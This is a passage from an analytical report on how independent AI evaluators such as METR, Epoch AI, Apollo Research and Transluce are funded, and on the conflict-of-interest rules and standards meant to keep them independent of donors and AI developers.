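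After falling short of its $6 million goal, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. An evaluator replacing $9.5 million a year with gifts of the same average size would need about 1,850 donors. A technical group like Apollo or Redwood would probably find this harder than MIRI would, because MIRI has been building an audience for more than twenty years.

Evaluators with a dominant funder might do better to build reserves than to look for hundreds of small donors. Redwood could cover more than two years of spending with almost no new income. But a funder may be reluctant to give money that will sit in a bank, and a large reserve can make other donors think the evaluator doesn't need them.

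### Project grants and standing support

A project grant ends when the project does, even if the funder still has money and still thinks well of the evaluator. The staff then need another grant to stay on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coordinal Research, an AI safety group whose founder published a postmortem in May 2026. Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, and he used up his savings during six-month application cycles in which he heard nothing from funders. He wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." This is one founder's account, and Coefficient Giving may have had good reasons to reject his application.

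*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026), the most direct study of this problem, argues that project funding can pay for a good individual evaluation but is poorly suited to maintaining the capacity to do evaluations. The twelve African evaluation projects it examined, from 2022 to 2025, all relied on time-limited resources such as research grants and free computing credits. One benchmark, IrokoBench, used five short-term sources that its creators had to apply for separately.

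None of the projects had all three of a permanent team, its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with the team and the mandate but no documented computing power of its own. Adan and colleagues count continuity as part of independence. An evaluator that is free to publish its findings today may still be unable to check the next version of the same model.

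The study is weaker evidence about METR or Epoch AI. It covers a small number of projects, many of them academic, in places where computing is scarce, and it doesn't compare similar evaluators that received different kinds of funding. Part of the link between controlling resources and being independent also follows from the study's definitions, a limitation noted in the paper. But the basic problem applies to American nonprofits too. METR's time horizon estimates are useful mainly because it has repeated them for years on new models, and a grant for testing a single model would not have paid for that.

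Epoch AI is well protected against losing a major funder. About 93% of the money it has received from Coefficient Giving was for general support. Its latest general grant, for $22.7 million, came 18 months after the previous one, for $8.5 million. If Epoch AI spent the earlier grant over those 18 months, it used about $5.7 million a year, and the new grant would last about four years at that rate. Epoch AI will probably spend faster as it grows, and it may not have received all the money yet.

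Epoch AI has one of the most concentrated donor lists of any evaluator, but it may be able to plan further ahead than a group with ten project grants. Replacing Coefficient Giving with several smaller project funders would lower the share of Epoch AI's funding that comes from its largest donor, but it could also make its work less stable.

Project grants have an advantage over free credits from the companies that supply AI models and computing. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Redwood paid for computing and model access itself in 2024. According to Siviq, it spent about $473,000 with two computing companies and $150,018 on access to OpenAI's models, together over a quarter of its spending apart from the transfer to Constellation. An evaluator that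 had just lost its main donor could save money by asking developers for free access, as METR already does, but it would then depend more on the companies it tests.

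## Which safeguards protect evaluators from their funders, and what do they leave open?

Evaluators have written more rules about developers' money than about donors' money. METR refuses gifts from developers' employees, but its published donation rule includes nothing about developers' shareholders who work elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's conflict of interest policy covers its staff's interests but not its funders' shares. A donor like Jaan Tallinn, who owns Anthropic shares and funds grants to evaluators, can satisfy almost every current rule.

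### METR's rule on employees' gifts

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once told potential donors that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, within limits. For example, senior decision-makers couldn't give, and employees' gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding. METR now can't accept any donation made "by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models.

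The limit of half was generous. METR recorded $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, so the limit would have allowed up to about $6.8 million that year from people whose employers METR tests. It also applied to employees as a group, so one wealthy employee could still have become METR's largest donor. A ban is easier to apply, because METR no longer has to decide who counts as a senior decision-maker, and easier to defend in a dispute like the one in September 2026. METR's pages for donors don't explain the change.

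The words "at the direction of" stop employees from giving through a donor-advised fund instead. But an engineer who left Anthropic last month may own the same shares as a colleague who stayed, and the wording bars only the colleague from donating. It also bars a junior Google engineer with a few thousand dollars of stock while allowing an outside investor with hundreds of millions.

Basing the ban on employment is practical because METR can ask donors where they work more easily than it can ask what they own, and because an employer has power over its staff that a company doesn't have over its shareholders. But the ban does little to address the critics' accusation, which concerns investors.

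Enforcing the ban may also depend on donors' honesty. METR receives some gifts in batches through the platform every.org. These gifts are unrestricted, so small donors can't use them to steer METR's work, but batching may make it harder for METR to notice an employee's gift.

METR's separate conflict of interest policy includes a test for staff, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes. METR records the potential conflicts of everyone working on a risk assessment and how each person contributed, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

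Bak-Coleman, a researcher who thinks AI evaluators only look independent, writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid the groups checking them.

The comparison is fair as a question about trust, but it leaves out how much of the money each evaluator receives. A test based on what outsiders believe has another problem, because a false rumor could make an evaluator fail it.

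METR could still apply its own test to its donors by recording each large funder's share of its income and any known stake in a developer, then asking the same question. Outsiders can't do this without knowing how much each funder gives.

### Transluce takes the money and reports it

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows gifts from developers and their employees, but requires Transluce to publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None of its revenue came from the companies themselves.

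Transluce's total of 38% would have met METR's old limit but breaks its new rule. That is a large share for an organization that evaluates models, and some readers will trust Transluce less because of it, but they know the figure. Readers of METR's reports know that no current employee is supposed to have given anything, but they don't know whether an outside shareholder supplied 1% of its money or 30%.

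Transluce's figures are also incomplete, since they cover employees but not outside investors and don't show whether the 32% came from one person or fifty. The number of donors affects the risk of a sudden loss of funding, because fifty people are unlikely to all stop giving for the same reason unless Anthropic's shares collapse.

Two other rules in the policy cover every donor, including foundations. Transluce won't take money on terms that give a funder editorial control or forbid Transluce to study a subject. The second rule is unusual because it deals with agenda-setting. It stops a funder from vetoing a question, but a funder can still influence the agenda by paying only for the questions it likes.

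Transluce's policy also requires it to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation, and to make the developer disclose this too. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

Epoch AI's donor list gives the amounts of nearly all the large gifts but doesn't mark which donors own shares in developers. Combining Epoch's amounts with Transluce's percentages, and adding outside shareholders, would give readers most of what they need. Donors who want privacy could remain anonymous, as long as their share of the income and any large stake in a developer were public.

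### Open Philanthropy's rules for its staff

An evaluator can also refuse money from a particular funder. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, reportedly avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. This account comes from one person's recollection in an online discussion, which doesn't identify the conflict. It may have been the marriage between Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and the center's founder, Paul Christiano. The center took Open Philanthropy's money in 2022, so it must have stopped avoiding the funder by then or started later.

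Funders can also manage such conflicts themselves. In a public summary of its policy from when it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that many of its staff have close ties to the groups that benefit from its grants. Each grant investigator (an employee who researches possible grants) must keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests that could cause a conflict, and update it at least once a year. The legal team picks out the serious conflicts and decides whether the investigator only has to tell the people approving the grant, needs an independent reviewer, or must withdraw completely.

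Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list. They are supposed to refuse gifts from grantees, and must disclose any worth over $50 that they can't politely decline.

These are sensible rules against favoritism, but they don't apply to the funder's own investments. An investigator who owned $10,000 of shares in a developer would have to declare a financial interest before recommending a grant to an evaluator that tests that developer, but the public summary includes no procedure for what happens if Moskovitz and Tuna's charity owned $4 billion of the same shares.

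It's also unclear whether the policy covers Tuna, who chairs the organization, or other board members. Protos quoted a commenter who argued that it would be a direct conflict if any Coefficient Giving board members were large personal donors to METR. Nothing shows that they are, but the summary doesn't mention personal donations to grantees.

### Apollo Research's norms and its new legal form

In November 2025, two months before it became a company, Apollo published four rules about conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids:

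- work for which the pay depends on the result
- grants or investments from an organization that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the evaluation contract
- work on an evaluation by anyone with a financial interest in the organization being evaluated
- work that would misrepresent Apollo's research

Apollo generally asks to be paid fair market value for its work. This makes it harder for a developer to disguise a favor as a large fee, but very few organizations sell these evaluations, so the fair price is hard to determine.

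All four rules concern the organization being evaluated or the people evaluating it. An investor or foundation could fund Apollo while owning a lot of Anthropic stock without breaking any of them.

This gap has mattered more since January 2026, when Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, joined by nine other investors, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission, but it didn't state in its announcement whether any of them own shares in the developers it tests.

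To protect itself against its new owners, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

Mission directors would therefore hold a third of the seats in either case. The other directors could outvote them unless Apollo has given the mission directors a veto, which the announcement doesn't mention. Kokotajlo may well object if investors want to drop research on dangerous models. He is less likely to notice if Apollo shares the blind spots of the AI safety movement, because he comes from that movement.

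The rules don't clearly cover Apollo's new product. Apollo is developing tools to monitor AI coding agents and plans to sell them first to leading companies that build or use such agents, some of which may be developers it evaluates. The second rule covers grants and investments, so product sales seem to be allowed. An evaluator that earned more from selling software to a developer than from testing the developer's models would have much the same problem as Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

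Apollo had warned its foundation funders that it might become a for-profit, and had said so publicly since 2023. The nonprofit's remaining money is supposed to go towards the same mission, for example by supporting research on scheming. But a foundation that wanted to support a nonprofit now has a grantee that also has to earn a return for investors.

### Standards for the whole field

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations, including METR and Transluce. In a 2026 open letter, it called on developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations.

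At least three AEF-1 requirements concern money and loyalty. The developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. It must also disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers specific ones, such as anyone on the evaluation also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

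Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says that the checklist's questions are too narrow. He points to METR's November report on Anthropic, where the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". This was accurate, but one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in the report's disclosure section, which Bak-Coleman cites, but anyone who read only the checklist would have missed them.

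The scientific journal PNAS requires authors to declare past competing interests as well as current ones, going back 48 months before submission. Under that rule, a METR researcher who left OpenAI shortly before contributing to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, would have had to declare the old job. Bak-Coleman found no mention of it in the report's checklist.

AEF-1's ban on financial control applies only to the developer being tested. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't prohibit the arrangement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart doctors have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines, under which someone with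 ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. He imagines an evaluator funded by his own father's charity, while the father is an investor in the company being evaluated. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch this. The general requirement to disclose potential conflicts might, but only if the evaluator decides that a donor's shares count as one. AEF-1 could easily add a question such as "Does anyone who supplies more than 10% of your income own a significant stake in this developer or a competitor?"

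*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, lists independence among its eight principles for audits, along with clarity, rigor, access to information and continuous monitoring. It also proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Because the paper is about verifying developers' claims, it focuses mainly on the relationship between auditor and developer. An auditor could meet a strict version of its independence standard and still get 96% of its donations from one foundation.

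Evaluators helped develop both documents. METR reported in November 2025 that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, and Apollo Research was among the 28 institutions behind *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators know a lot about what a developer can hide from a tester, but they have a conflict of interest in deciding how much their own donors should have to disclose.

### How the safeguards compare

The table also includes a limit on how much of an evaluator's funding can come from any one funder, multi-year unrestricted grants, and divestment, in which a funder sells its shares in developers.

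| Safeguard | Biased findings | Agenda-setting | Capture | Funding cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lets readers discount a result, but the incentive stays | Shows who paid for which subject | Reveals shared funders but not friendships | No help |
| Excluding some donors | Removes their influence | Little effect | Little effect if the remaining donors think alike | Often makes it worse |
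| Limit on one funder's share | Makes it cheaper to annoy a funder | Weakens any one funder's choices | Little effect if the funders think alike | Strong protection |
| Multi-year unrestricted grants | Helps until renewal is near | Strong protection during the grant | Little effect | Delays it |
| Recusal | Works for staff, not for an evaluator's main donor | No help | Helps with friendships | No help |
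| Divestment by the funder | Removes the financial motive | No help | No help | Protects against a fall in AI shares |

Recusal works only when someone else can do the job. METR can take a researcher with a friend at Anthropic off a review of Anthropic if it has enough staff, but Epoch AI can't recuse itself from work involving its main donor.

A limit on one funder's share also limits concentration overall. If no funder supplies more than a fraction c of the income, each squared share s² is at most c × s. The shares add up to 1, so the Herfindahl index is at most c and the effective number of funders is at least 1/c. A limit of one third guarantees at least three effective funders. The guarantee fails if two of the funders draw on the same person's money, as with Tallinn and the fund he mostly pays for.

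But a limit can't create new donors. Epoch's other listed donors have given about $2.2 million since 2022. Under a limit of one third, Coefficient Giving could have added at most $1.1 million, leaving Epoch with $3.3 million instead of $50 million. Epoch probably couldn't have produced FrontierMath with that budget. A more realistic rule for a group like Epoch would lower the limit gradually, say from 90% to 70% over several years, to give it time to find other donors.

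Multi-year unrestricted grants change when a funder's influence matters, though they don't reduce concentration. An evaluator that annoys its funder in the first year of a four-year grant has three years to find another, while one that does so a month before renewal has only a month. A funder could reduce this pressure by deciding on renewal a year before the grant ends.

Divestment is the only safeguard discussed here that removes a financial interest without reducing the money available to evaluators. Moskovitz and Tuna haven't divested, as far as anyone knows. If their nonprofit vehicle sold its Anthropic shares, it would have the same money in another form, and a harsh evaluation of the company wouldn't cost it anything. Selling has been much easier since Anthropic went public, though the vehicle may have to wait for restrictions on early shareholders to end.

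The charity might still prefer to keep the shares because they could be worth much more later and pay for more grants. Epoch makes a similar argument for its own AI investments. But a foundation that funds the people testing Anthropic has a better reason to sell than most shareholders.

Capture is the hardest problem for these rules to fix, because an evaluator could publish every donation, refuse every shareholder and still have ten equal funders who all came to AI through the same movement. Money from foundations such as Pew and Packard probably helps more than another policy would, because their staff didn't start out with that movement's ideas about AI.

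### The cost of refusing money

Excluding shareholders and developers' employees shrinks a pool of donors that is already small. If an evaluator gives up a fraction e of its income, every remaining funder's share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e). Transluce got 38% of its 2025 revenue from developers' employees. If it had refused those gifts, each remaining share would have grown by about 61%, so a foundation with a 31% share would have had 50%. Transluce would have had less reason to please Anthropic's employees but more reason to please the foundation.

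Capping this kind of money would cost an evaluator less than banning it. With a cap of 20% of revenue, Transluce could have kept about two-fifths of the employees' gifts. It would have lost about 23% of its revenue, compared with 38% under a ban, and the foundation's share would have risen to 40%. METR's old rule was also a cap, but a much higher one.

Excluding donors can reduce funding concentration if the excluded donor is the dominant one. If Epoch had refused every donor linked to an Anthropic stake, its effective number of funders would have risen from 1.09 to 3.8, but it would have received only $965,000, about 2% of the roughly $50 million on its list.

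The trade-off also depends on how well known the evaluator is. METR raised so much in 2026 that it can probably afford its ban on employees' gifts. A new group with two interested donors, one of them an Anthropic engineer, may have to choose between accepting the engineer's gift and never starting. The choice will get harder as Anthropic's employees become free to sell and donate their shares.

For a new group, I think a low cap with full disclosure makes more sense than a ban. The group could tighten the rule as it found other donors, as METR seems to have done.

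### Other sources of money

Other ways of paying evaluators would replace their dependence on donors with dependence on someone else. Fees would make them depend on developers for repeat business, and government money on politicians and the next budget. A levy, or a pooled fund that developers pay into, such as the one proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would make them depend on whoever runs the pool. In October 2026, after the leading developers had promised to bring in outside evaluators, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators.
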